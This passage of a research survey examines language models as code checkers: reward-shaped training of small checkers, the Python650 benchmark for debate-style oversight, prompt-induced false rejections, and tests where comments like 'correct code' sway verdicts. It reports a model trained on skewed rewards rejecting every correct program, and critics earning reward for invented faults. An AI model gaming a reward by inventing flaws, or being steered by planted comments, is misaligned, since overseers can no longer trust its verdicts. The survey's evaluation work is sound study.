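A trained checker can shift in the same way if its reward changes. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small models from 2024 to judge short Python functions, half correct and half made faulty by a mechanical change in one place. Accepting a function always earned a fixed reward, b. Rejecting it earned a reward, r, only if the model also gave an input that exposed a fault. If the model gives such an input for a faulty function with probability p, rejecting the function earns pr on average, and the ratio pr/b compares that with the reward for accepting it.

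At a ratio of 0.95, both models ended up detecting at most 3% of the faulty functions. At a ratio of 2, they rejected 21% and 22% of the correct functions, about as many as before this training. At a ratio of 3, they detected 93% and 87% of the faulty functions but rejected 55% and 48% of the correct ones. Each model had only one run at each of the two higher ratios.

Bottman and Oblomkov also trained one model only on faulty functions. It soon detected 92% of them, but after 30 training steps it rejected every correct function in the test set, up from 20% before training. Most of CriticGPT's training programs were faulty too, but OpenAI told raters to favour accurate critiques, while the small model's reward did not penalise invented bugs.

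## Python650: bugs selected because GPT-4 had missed them

OpenAI's contractors were supposed to keep a bug only if a language model missed it at least once. Recchia and colleagues applied a stricter version of this rule to build Python650, the programming part of their FindTheFlaws collection. GPT-4 inserted the bugs and then judged the programs, and a faulty program entered the set only if GPT-4 called it correct. Unlike the CriticGPT experiments, Python650 also includes an equal number of correct programs, so it can be used to measure each checker's false-alarm rate.

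### How the set came about

The problems come from Project CodeNet, a large public collection of programs submitted to programming-contest websites. IBM released it in 2021. Each problem's written description serves as the specification, and the collection records which submissions the websites accepted.

Recchia and colleagues made the faulty half in four steps:

1. They took a problem and a working solution written by a person.
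2. They told gpt-4-0314, the version of GPT-4 from March 2023, to insert a subtle bug.
3. They ran the problem's original tests to confirm that the changed program failed.
4. They asked gpt-4-0314 whether the changed program was correct, and kept it if the answer was yes.

This produced 325 faulty programs. The other half of the set is 325 correct programs for different problems, so a checker is never given both the correct and the faulty version of the same program.

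A standard exercise can illustrate the procedure. The specification gives the price of something on each of n days, with n at least 2, and asks for the largest value of a later price minus an earlier one. The answer may be negative. This program works:

```python
n = int(input())
prices = [int(input()) for _ in range(n)]
lowest = prices[0]
best = prices[1] - prices[0]
for p in prices[1:]:
    best = max(best, p - lowest)
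    lowest = min(lowest, p)
print(best)
```

To insert a bug, a model could change the fourth line to `best = 0`, which many programmers would write without thinking. The program now fails only when the price falls every day. For the prices 9, 7 and 4, it prints 0 instead of −2. Six different prices in random order fall every day only once in 720 times, so someone has to write a test for this case deliberately. If the original tests include one, the program fails it, which confirms the bug. The program then goes into the set if GPT-4 reads it and finds nothing wrong.

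The tests matter more here than they would in an unselected set, because keeping only the edits that a checker accepts raises the share of harmless ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 edits, 20 of which happen to be harmless. If a checker catches 70% of the real bugs and accepts all the harmless edits, 294 real bugs and 20 harmless edits remain, so the share of mislabelled programs rises from 2% to more than 6%. Requiring each edited program to fail a sound test removes this problem, but it doesn't detect hidden bugs in the half labelled correct.

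People provided a further check. Two annotators with programming expertise reviewed each item, and they agreed 96.6% of the time. Recchia and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With half the programs faulty, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is (0.966 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.932 out of a maximum of 1. The annotators considered 633 of the finished set's 648 problems unambiguous enough to use. The published scores are based on these 633, of which 317 are faulty programs and 316 are correct.

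### What a missed bug tells us about the next checker

Choosing bugs that GPT-4 had missed is a form of *adversarial selection*, in which researchers use a model's failures to decide what goes into a test. This makes the test harder, but how much harder depends on which model is tested.

GPT-4's answers vary between attempts, so it would usually find some of the bugs it missed once. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 inserted bugs, GPT-4 might have a 20% chance of finding each of 500 hard bugs and an 80% chance of finding each of 500 easy ones. On average, it would miss 400 hard bugs and 100 easy ones. If the researchers kept those 500 and asked GPT-4 again, it would find about 80 of each kind, or 32% in total. Selection would therefore lower its detection rate from 50% to 32%, even though it found none of these 500 bugs the first time.

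Selecting bugs that GPT-4 missed may raise the difficulty less for other models than for GPT-4. If the bugs another model misses were unrelated to those GPT-4 misses, the selection wouldn't make the bugs any harder for that model. In practice, bugs that are hard for one model are probably often hard for others, because models learn from much the same code. Python650 has no comparison group of bugs that GPT-4 did find, so nobody can work out the size of this effect from the published scores.

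Filters of this kind can remove most of the errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors that language models inserted into scientific papers, only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's passed a filter that removed easy ones. The remaining errors are unusually hard to detect, so the detection rate on them will tend to be lower than on the errors the same model inserts in general. Recchia and colleagues say on their project page that most of their flaws were designed to be hard to detect, but that the difficulty varies a lot between items.

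### Five checkers on the same programs

Each model had one attempt per program at the plain task of judging it correct or flawed. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, gives results for five models, converted here into detection and false-alarm rates with their 95% intervals:

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 97.8% (96.2–99.4%) | 3.5% (1.4–5.6%) |
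| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 93.2% (90.4–96.1%) | 19.4% (15.1–23.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 89.9% (86.6–93.2%) | 39.6% (34.2–44.9%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 64.4% (59.3–69.4%) | 29.1% (24.2–34.0%) |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 57.9% (52.4–63.3%) | 17.5% (13.3–21.7%) |

OpenAI's o3-mini missed 7 of the 317 bugs and rejected 11 of the 316 correct programs. It was the only model in this group built to reason at length before every answer, which is a likely reason for its lead, though the models differ in many other ways. It came out less than two years after the version of GPT-4 that had missed all the bugs in the set.

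Both Claude models found about nine in ten bugs, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rejected 125 of the 316 correct programs. Its successor found slightly more bugs and raised half as many false alarms. GPT-4o and Llama missed far more bugs than the others, and Llama also raised more false alarms than GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's detection rate covers only 299 faulty programs, because its answers for another 18 didn't follow the required format. The rate would be 54.6% if it had got all 18 wrong and 60.3% if it had got them all right, and GPT-4o would rank last in both cases.

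The published F1 scores, which use "correct" as the positive class, put these models in a different order. GPT-4o gets 0.741 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.709, even though Claude found far more of the bugs. With "faulty" as the positive class, the same verdicts give Claude 0.784 and GPT-4o 0.657. Llama's published score of 0.686 is hardly better than the 0.666 that a checker would get by accepting every program, but Llama did distinguish faulty programs from correct ones to some extent, rejecting 64% of the faulty programs and 29% of the correct ones.

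### When only one program in twenty is faulty

Half of Python650 is faulty, and in most collections of working code the share would be much lower, which lowers a checker's precision. If a share b of the programs is faulty, and the checker has detection rate D and false-alarm rate F, its precision is

b × D / (b × D + (1 − b) × F).

If 50 of 1,000 programs were faulty and each checker kept its detection and false-alarm rates from Python650, o3-mini would find about 49 of the bugs and raise about 33 false alarms on the 950 correct programs, so about 60% of its alarms would be real. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would find 45 bugs but raise 376 false alarms, so only about 11% of its alarms would be real.

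| Checker | Bugs found, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Alarms that are real | Flagged programs to read per bug found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 49 | 33 | 60% | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47 | 184 | 20% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 166 | 15% | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45 | 376 | 11% | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 276 | 10% | 9.6 |

Someone who picked programs at random would have to read 20 for each faulty one. Checking only the programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flags cuts that reading by about half, but the reader will find nothing wrong in eight out of nine of them and may well stop taking the alarms seriously. GPT-4o's alarms are correct slightly more often, but it misses 21 bugs instead of 5. Which model is better depends on how harmful a missed bug is compared with a wasted review.

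The formula is easier to use with odds. Before a program is checked, the odds that it is faulty are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. An alarm multiplies those odds by D/F, which is about 28 for o3-mini and 2.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The odds become 28 to 19 with o3-mini, slightly better than even, but only 2.3 to 19 with Claude. For half of the alarms to be real, about 3.5% of the programs have to be faulty if o3-mini checks them, and about 31% if Claude 3.5 Sonnet does.

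Because the false-alarm rate is the denominator of D/F, better detection hardly helps a checker that raises many false alarms. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet found all 50 bugs, the share of its alarms that are real would rise only from 11% to 12%. For the same reason, testing on ordinary bugs instead of adversarially selected ones would probably raise the detection rates but leave the last two columns of the table much the same.

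The figure for o3-mini is uncertain because it depends on a false-alarm rate estimated from 11 programs. The share of alarms that are real would be 79% at one end of the 95% interval for that rate and 48% at the other. All of these numbers also depend on the assumption that the correct programs a reviewer sees are like accepted solutions to contest problems, which are short, self-contained and come with a fairly exact specification.

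Acceptances are more reliable than alarms in this setting because most programs are correct. Before checking, 1 in 20 programs would be faulty. Among the programs each model accepts, that would fall to about 1 in 830 for o3-mini, 1 in 115 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 1 in 38 for GPT-4o.

### How good were the experts?

The paper's 2026 conference version adds newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini from April 2025 and Claude Opus 4 from May 2025. On the plain task, o3 did best, with an F1 of 0.981, just below the expert baseline's 0.984. On 633 programs, these scores correspond to roughly twelve wrong verdicts for o3 and ten for the baseline, and the intervals (0.970–0.992 and 0.975–0.994) mostly overlap.

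The human baseline is one annotator scored against the other, so it measures how often two people agree, and it isn't a human score on the same test o3 took. If both annotators overlooked the same bug, the baseline would count that as a success, whereas o3 would lose a point for overlooking it. When the annotators disagree, the one serving as the baseline loses a point even if the other made the mistake.

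The baseline also comes from the items that remained after the annotators' review had removed the unclear ones. Removing unclear items makes sense for a test, but it excludes some of the programs people would be most likely to disagree on. So the two scores support the claim that o3 judged these programs about as reliably as careful experts agree with each other. They don't measure how many bugs a programmer would find in these programs under ordinary working conditions. The CriticGPT experiments, in which people wrote their own reviews, come closer to measuring that.

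### Judging an argument about the program

In many of the oversight methods that FindTheFlaws is meant to test, the judge reads more than the program. In *debate*, for example, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker model or a person decides between them. Python650 therefore includes two arguments for every program, both written by a language model, one claiming that the program is correct and the other that it is faulty. The annotators reviewed the arguments and described their flaws.

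In the falling-prices bug, `best` starts at 0, but the specification calls for the largest difference between a later and an earlier price and has no option of not trading. A plausible argument for the wrong verdict might be that 0 is safe because a trader who sees no profit can decline to trade, which would be right for a slightly different problem.

In the Meta Python650 variant, the checker reads the problem, the program and one argument, then has to decide whether the argument describes the program's correctness accurately and explain its decision. If the argument defends the wrong verdict, a grader compares the explanation with an annotator's description of what is wrong with the argument. The set has 633 arguments for the wrong verdict and 319 arguments for the right verdict in which the annotators found nothing wrong.

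| Checker | Rejected arguments for the wrong verdict | Rejected sound arguments | Named the experts' error in arguments for the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 4.4% | 59.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.8% | 21.9% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.8% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.2% | 39.2% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.4% | 18.0% | 44.7% |

Accuracy would be misleading here because two thirds of the arguments are flawed, so a checker that rejected every argument would score 66.5%. Llama scored 69.7% and GPT-4o scored 70.9%.

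When o3-mini judged the programs alone, it gave the wrong verdict on 18 of 633, or just under 3%. If it had reached the same verdicts when checking arguments, and accepted only the arguments that agreed with them, it would have accepted about 3% of the arguments for the wrong verdict, but it accepted 13%. The two tasks have different prompts, which may explain part of the increase, but the obvious explanation is that reading an argument for the wrong verdict sometimes led the model to abandon a correct verdict it could reach by itself. This matters for debate, where the judge has to resist such arguments.

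In the conference version, the best F1 on this task was 0.970, again from o3, and the expert baseline was 0.890. The two annotators almost always agreed about the programs but evidently agreed less about the arguments. This is not very surprising, since a program either meets its specification or doesn't, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a loosely worded sentence in an otherwise good argument is a mistake.

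The models' explanations were weaker than their verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 92% of the arguments for the wrong verdict but identified the error the experts had found in only 54%. The best model in the conference version, apparently o3, identified it in 76.8%. The baseline was 59.6%, which is how often one annotator's description matched the other's when the grader was given it in place of a model's.

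A baseline that low makes the models' scores hard to interpret. An argument can contain several mistakes, and two careful readers may each describe a different one. The grader had only one annotator's description, so it would mark a model wrong for naming a different real mistake. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the low scores may reflect how hard it is to get consistent descriptions from anyone, rather than a limit of the models.

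### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

An argument can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Someone could say that the falling-prices program is faulty because it updates `lowest` after the comparison and so uses an out-of-date minimum. But that order is correct, because updating `lowest` later ensures that the purchase comes before the sale. A judge who checks only the verdict would count this argument as a success, even though a programmer who followed it would swap two correct lines and leave the actual bug, `best = 0`, in place.

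The annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that defended the right verdict, almost exactly half, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the argument behind it is sound. That rate may not hold for models that reach a correct verdict by themselves. The set has one argument for each side of every program, and a model that has to argue that a program is faulty must name some fault, whether or not it has found the real one.

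Recchia and colleagues made these cases a separate task, Alt Meta Python650, which had 314 arguments after they removed the unreliable items. Every argument reaches the right verdict, so the task tests only whether the checker can say what is wrong with the reasoning. Scores were much lower on this task. In the first version of the paper, o3-mini named the experts' error in 23.6% of the arguments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 19.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 16.6%, GPT-4o in 9.1% and Llama in 6.7%. The best result in the conference version was 40.1%, against an expert baseline of 26.4%.

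The researchers reviewed the failures by hand and found that models and annotators alike often overlooked subtle errors in arguments with the right conclusion. When the conclusion is wrong, the reader has a reason to look for a faulty step, and can find it by working out the right answer and seeing where the argument departs from it. When the conclusion is right, the reader has to check every step without that help.

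The low baseline is an even stronger warning here than before. If two experts name the same error only about a quarter of the time, many of these arguments probably contain several small faults or one that is open to dispute. A model can then score below 100% without having missed anything that a reasonable person would insist on. The best model's lead over the baseline is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model may have written longer explanations that touched on more of the possible faults, and the scores don't show whether it did.

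The task does reveal a risk in training. If a developer rewards a critic whenever the judge reaches the right verdict, a critic that invents a fault in a buggy program earns the same reward as one that finds the actual bug. CriticGPT's raters guarded against this by checking whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug. Recchia and colleagues point out that most experiments on debate and similar methods have measured only whether the judge's final decision was right, so they don't show whether the judge was following genuine or specious objections.

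### A model as grader

A Claude model, rather than a person, compared all these explanations with the annotators' descriptions. The conference paper calls this grader Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gives the identifier of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is unclear which was used. Both were also among the models tested. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their grader may favour certain styles of explanation.

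If the grader favored explanations written like its own, the Claude models would have benefited. This can't explain the top scores, since OpenAI's o3 did best on the Python tasks. It could affect smaller differences, such as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60.6% and o3-mini's 59.9% in the table above, but that gap is well within the statistical uncertainty. A preference for the way models write in general would be harder to notice and more serious, because it would also lower the expert baseline. The plain verdicts on programs don't have this problem because they are only compared with the label.

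### Old problems and newer models

CodeNet and the contest websites behind it had been public for years when the newer models were trained, so a model may have been trained on many accepted solutions to the problem it is judging. This could make a bug easier to detect, because the faulty line differs from the usual solution. It could also make the bug harder to detect, since Gu and colleagues found that models tend to mistake a program's expected behaviour for its actual behaviour. Nobody has separated the two effects on Python650. One way would be to repeat the whole procedure with problems that appeared after a model's training data ended and see whether the scores change.

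Models newer than those in the paper could also have been trained on the answers, because Recchia and colleagues published the programs, the labels and the full record of their evaluations.

The plain task also leaves little room to measure improvement over o3. A perfect checker would correct only about a dozen of o3's verdicts, and in some of those the label may be wrong or the specification unclear. The newest model that Recchia and colleagues tested dates from May 2025, and a checker from 2026 could be much better than o3 without scoring much higher. The arguments with right conclusions leave more room to measure improvement, if someone first settles what the correct answers are.

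The plain task remains useful for its intended purpose, which is oversight experiments that need a weak judge, a stronger model for it to oversee, and reliable labels hidden from both. Python650 provides the labels, and Llama 3.3 can serve as the judge because it misses a third of the bugs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet misses 7%. A researcher can give the weaker model a method such as debate and measure how much of the gap between the two models it closes.

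## Checkers that reject correct programs

On Python650, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected two in five correct programs, while GPT-4o more often accepted faulty ones. These tendencies can change with the prompt. Jin and Chen found that GPT-4o also rejects most correct programs when asked to explain and fix what is wrong with them.

### Correct programs and three prompts

In their first paper, from 2025, Jin and Chen gave three models only correct programs, taken from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. MBPP contains several hundred simple Python tasks, most with a one-sentence description. QuixBugs contains 40 classic algorithms, each in a faulty and a corrected version, and Jin and Chen used the corrected ones.

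Each model judged every program with three prompts: verdict only, with explanation, and with explanation and fix. These are the false-alarm rates, in that order:

| Checker | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48%, 78%, 89% | 36%, 62%, 69% | 38%, 50%, 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41%, 43%, 47% | 34%, 35%, 39% | 28%, 25%, 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22%, 31%, 33% | 43%, 34%, 45% | 20%, 23%, 25% |

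The longer prompts strongly affected GPT-4o's results on all three sets. They affected the other two models much less, and Claude raised fewer false alarms on MBPP when it had to explain its verdict.

### Adding a faulty version of every program

Jin and Chen (2026) paired more than 700 correct programs with faulty versions under the same specifications. The faulty HumanEval programs came from an existing collection in which each solution has an inserted bug. For MBPP, they took the beginnings of faulty solutions from another collection and completed some of them with the rest of the correct solution. A program spliced this way may be more obviously wrong than one with a carefully chosen bug, so the MBPP detection rates may be slightly too high.

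The six types of bug are missing logic, excess logic, and the wrong operator, variable, value or function. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from September 2025) and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. By default, none of these models reasons at length before answering.

The table gives the detection rate first and the false-alarm rate second:

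| Checker | Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict only | 98% / 26% | 96% / 36% |
| | With explanation | 100% / 59% | 100% / 74% |
| | With explanation and fix | 100% / 73% | nearly 100% / 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict only | 98% / 26% | 93% / 59% |
| | With explanation | 99% / 34% | 93% / 56% |
| | With explanation and fix | 99% / 36% | 95% / 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict only | 91% / 26% | 90% / 35% |
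| | With explanation | 93% / 23% | 89% / 35% |
| | With explanation and fix | 95% / 34% | 92% / 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict only | 83% / 57% | 96% / 75% |
| | With explanation | 93% / 87% | 99.6% / 92% |
| | With explanation and fix | 94% / 84% | 98% / 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Verdict only | 93% / 36% | 95% / 61% |
| | With explanation | 85% / 31% | 93% / 48% |
| | With explanation and fix | 95% / 49% | 96% / 74% |

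The longer prompts caught some extra bugs but caused many more false alarms. On HumanEval, GPT-4o missed 4 faulty programs when it gave only a verdict and none when it also had to explain and repair, but its false alarms rose from 43 to 120. On MBPP, it could catch at most 19 more bugs, while its false alarms rose from 184 to 451.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less, but it rejected more than half of the correct MBPP programs with every prompt. Mistral became more lenient when it had to explain its verdict and much stricter when it also had to supply a fix. Longer prompts therefore affect models differently, although all five raised more false alarms on both sets with the longest prompt than with the shortest.

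No model rejected every program, but a few combinations of model and prompt rejected nearly all of them. When prompted to explain its answer, Llama rejected about 96% of all MBPP programs, correct and faulty. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected about 94% and Llama 93%. A rejection from such a checker is weak evidence that a program is faulty. An acceptance is rare but still informative, since 43 of the 45 MBPP programs that Llama accepted with the explanation prompt were correct.

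On QuixBugs, with the longest prompt, Llama rejected more of the correct programs (31 of 40) than the faulty ones (28 of 40). The set is too small to show that Llama did worse than chance, but its verdicts clearly didn't help separate correct programs from faulty ones.

The individual rates are less stable than they look in the table. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval with the shortest prompt was 48% in the 2025 paper and 26% in the 2026 paper. The two papers used different copies of HumanEval, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. Jin and Chen also tried only one wording of each prompt and acknowledge that small wording changes could shift the rates. GPT-4o's false alarms rose with longer prompts on all three sets in both papers, so that finding is better supported than any single rate.

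### Why a request for a fix produces rejections

Jin and Chen argue that requiring a model to justify its answer and repair the code leads it to treat the code as if it needs repair. The longest prompt encourages this because its lengthy instructions for an explanation and a fix apply only if the verdict is "no".

Writing an explanation is unlikely to have led the models to report bugs that weren't there, because the two longer prompts ask for the verdict first. A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so if it followed the instructions, its explanation came too late to influence the verdict. The request for an explanation and a fix seems to have been enough to cause the false reports.

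Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare each model's verdicts with its explanations, without judging the code. They found 61 contradictions between GPT-4o's own verdicts and explanations as a checker. In 93% of them, GPT-4o had rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. We would expect this if the prompt pushed the verdict towards "no" and the model then couldn't find a fault to report.

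Gemini and the two open models mostly made the opposite mistake, accepting a program and then describing a fault in it. This mistake accounts for 88% of Gemini's 147 contradictions, 73% of Llama's 98 and 72% of Mistral's 158. A developer who reads only the verdict would miss the warning, which may or may not be correct.

Two other prompts from the 2025 paper suggest that reasoning itself isn't the problem. Both ask for an analysis before the verdict, and neither asks for a fix:

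- The *two-phase reflective prompt* tells the model to list everything the specification requires, then check the program against each item.
- The *behavioural comparison prompt* tells the model to summarise what the program should do, describe what it actually does, and compare the two.

On HumanEval, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate fell from 48% to 28% with the first prompt and to 15% with the second. Jin and Chen describe the first change as 61 percentage points, but by their own figures, it was 19.6. Results on other sets were mixed. On MBPP, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 52% with the first prompt and fell to 31% with the second. The comparison prompt lowered false alarms in seven of the nine pairings of a model with a set, left them unchanged in one and raised them in one.

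These prompts may be an easy remedy, but this experiment also used only correct programs. A prompt that made the models accept programs without checking them properly would have produced the same improvement.

### The faults that models invent

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections into categories according to the main complaint. Four categories make up 87% of them. The counting function from the beginning, which correctly returns how many elements of a list are at least k, can illustrate each one with a made-up complaint:

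| Category | Share | Example of such a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The loop doesn't count the elements properly. |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The function should raise an error for an empty list. |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | The comparison should be `>` instead of `>=`. |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The function should return the elements, not their number. |

The remaining complaints concerned unlikely edge cases, types of input that the specification doesn't mention, imagined crashes, speed, readability and rounding, or were too vague to classify. Complaints about speed and style were rare, so telling a model to ignore them wouldn't prevent many false alarms.

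Almost half of the explanations claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. The complaints about boundary mistakes were more specific, but Jin and Chen suggest that models report these mistakes because they are common in real code, without evidence that the program contains one. They recommend asking the model to quote the requirement that the program violates and to give an input that shows the violation. Someone can then run the program on that input and compare the output with the model's claim.

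The explanations for correct rejections weren't always right either. With the longest prompt, the models named the right type of bug in 44–65% of the faulty programs they rejected on HumanEval, 52–75% on MBPP and 38–58% on QuixBugs. They named the right symptom in at least 91% on every set, but this is easy because the symptom is usually a wrong output.

The scoring of bug types is probably too harsh. In one example, a loop that counts the digits of a number should stop when the number reaches 0, but the faulty version stops at 12. The model correctly identified the faulty condition, `n != 12`, and the right stopping value, 0. It lost the point because it labeled the fault "missing logic", while the official label was a wrong value.

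### Running the repair

A model that rejects a program and supplies a fix has also supplied a way to test its verdict. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests, and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the specification. What happens next depends on the results:

- If both programs pass and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary and the filter accepts the original.
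- If the original passes and the fix fails, the model has broken a working program, so the filter also accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter uses only the benchmark's tests and asks the model to judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests as guidance. The rejection stands if this doesn't settle the matter.

With the longest prompt, the filter lowered the five models' average false-alarm rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The detection rate never fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on MBPP dropped from 89% to 40%, and it still caught more than 99% of the faulty programs.

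These are large improvements, but the filter relies on the same tests that define which programs are correct. A reviewer with those tests could run them on the original program, which should clear every correct program in the set without a model. The filter would be more useful if it worked with the generated tests alone, since many reviewers have no others, but Jin and Chen give no separate result for that case.

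### Wrong rejections on a harder set of functions

HumanEval and MBPP consist of short, self-contained functions. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) used CoderEval, in which many functions depend on other code. They first removed tasks with unreliable tests, including some whose tests passed a function that did nothing, which left 184 tasks in Java and 190 in Python.

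Eight models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4-turbo, wrote solutions and judged all of them, along with a correct human solution for each task. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge but still made many errors. In Java, it detected 50% of the faulty functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python, it detected 65% and rejected 54%. It therefore tended to accept Java code and reject Python code. Limiting the test to functions with no outside dependencies made no real difference.

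The choice of prompt seemed to matter much less than in Jin and Chen's experiments. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the tests, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.17 in Java when it had to give reasons and 0.16 when it didn't. In Python, it was 0.07 and 0.05. This is fairly weak evidence against a general rule that asking for reasons makes checkers worse, because a checker can miss fewer bugs but reject more correct programs with little change in kappa, and because none of these prompts asked for a fix.

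Crupi and colleagues read 15 wrong rejections by each model. In 33% of cases, the model hallucinated, either criticising statements that weren't in the function or claiming that the function lacked something it had. In another 19%, the model misunderstood the code. Less common causes included criticisms of functions defined elsewhere and of qualities other than correctness. In a few cases, the model was right and the tests had missed a bug.

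The judges rejected correct programs especially often when people had written them. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human solutions in Java, all of which passed the tests, and GPT-3.5 rejected 72%. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model than code from another model. The difference may also arise because the human solutions cover every task, while the models' correct solutions come mostly from tasks that were easy for them. Either way, Jin and Chen's false-alarm rates may somewhat overstate the rate for model-written code, because the correct programs in the benchmarks are reference solutions written by people.

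### Comments, names and unused code

If a checker understands a program, it should give the same verdict on a rewritten version that behaves the same way. Crupi and colleagues tested this with 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 had accepted. They turned `for` loops into `while` loops, swapped the branches of conditions, renamed variables or made similar changes. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones, and GPT-3.5 rejected about half in both languages.

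Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between attempts. The researchers chose the functions because both models had accepted them once, so the models would probably have rejected some of them on a second reading even without any changes.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured the effect of surface changes on correct and faulty programs. They took 200 problems from beginner programming contests in each of five languages, with one accepted and one wrong solution to each problem. After removing all the comments, they made one of six changes that don't affect what a program does. The table gives detection and false-alarm rates for the Python programs:

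| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% / 15% | 64% / 20% | 81% / 36% | 84% / 51% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 51% / 8% | 52% / 12% | 65% / 17% | 58% / 17% |
| Comment saying an expert wrote it | 61% / 15% | 60% / 19% | 81% / 37% | 84% / 54% |
| Comment saying a beginner wrote it | 71% / 20% | 68% / 24% | 87% / 47% | 85% / 51% |
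| Comments describing the wrong task | 83% / 40% | 77% / 31% | 86% / 51% | 93% / 76% |
| Long random variable names | 55% / 13% | 52% / 16% | 69% / 27% | 82% / 50% |
| An unused function | 67% / 22% | 57% / 18% | 80% / 39% | 83% / 56% |

A comment that merely called the program correct made all four models accept more programs, both correct and incorrect. Comments describing the wrong task made all four reject more. The rejection rates for correct and incorrect programs usually moved in the same direction, so the comments mostly changed how willing the models were to reject code and had a smaller effect on how well they could tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

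Llama is the clearest example. It rejected half of the correct programs without the "correct code" comment and 17% with it. The comment also made it miss more bugs, but its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 71% because it had been rejecting too many programs. A developer can't rely on the comment, though, since anyone who wants a faulty program accepted can add it too.

Other results are harder to explain. Replacing sensible variable names with 24 random letters made GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude more lenient, although most people would find the code harder to read. When Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions, which made the programs more than five times as long, Gemini's detection rate fell from 64% to 47% and its false-alarm rate from 20% to 11%. The models may take length and complexity as signs of competent work, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

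The researchers also asked Gemini to write test cases before judging each program. This made it less sensitive to misleading comments, but its false-alarm rate on unchanged programs rose from 20% to 36%, while its detection rate rose only from 64% to 70%. As with Jin and Chen's longer prompts, asking for more checking mostly made the model reject more programs.

### When the specification is ambiguous

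A rejection is a mistake only if the specification clearly allows what the program does. Suppose a specification says "remove the duplicates from a list". For [1, 2, 2, 3], one programmer would return [1, 2, 3], while another might return [1, 3], treating both 2s as duplicates. If the benchmark's solution follows one reading and the checker uses the other, its rejection counts as a false alarm under the benchmark's label, even though the checker's reading is also reasonable.

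Jin and Chen accept that a checker may reject a correct program because of a reasonable but different reading of its specification, but they didn't measure how often this happens. Their results offer some evidence that it does. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave only a verdict, it rejected 59% of the correct MBPP programs and 26% of the correct HumanEval ones. MBPP's specifications are mostly single sentences, while HumanEval's usually include examples that rule out some readings. About a quarter of the invented faults are added requirements or misread specifications, and some of those may be reasonable interpretations that the researchers counted as errors.

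Ambiguity in the specifications can't alone explain the effect of the prompts. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval rose from 26% to 73% even though the specifications and programs stayed the same. Ambiguity may make the effect larger, because asking a model to find faults could lead it to choose the strictest reading of a vague sentence, but even then the rejections depend at least partly on the prompt.

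Other experiments also suggest that ambiguity is only part of the cause. Crupi and colleagues blamed ambiguous requirements for 27% of the wrong acceptances they examined, but didn't list them among the main causes of wrong rejections. On Python650, whose annotators removed unclear problems, o3-mini raised far fewer false alarms than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the specifications were clear enough for a better checker to avoid many of them.

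Jin and Chen's filter could help estimate how many of these rejections come from ambiguity. If a model rejects a program because it interpreted the task differently, its fix should follow that interpretation and fail the benchmark's tests. If the rejection has no basis, the fix will often behave like the original. The filter accepts the original program in both cases, and Jin and Chen report only the combined result. Counting the two cases separately would give at least a rough estimate, although a fix can also fail because the model made a new mistake.

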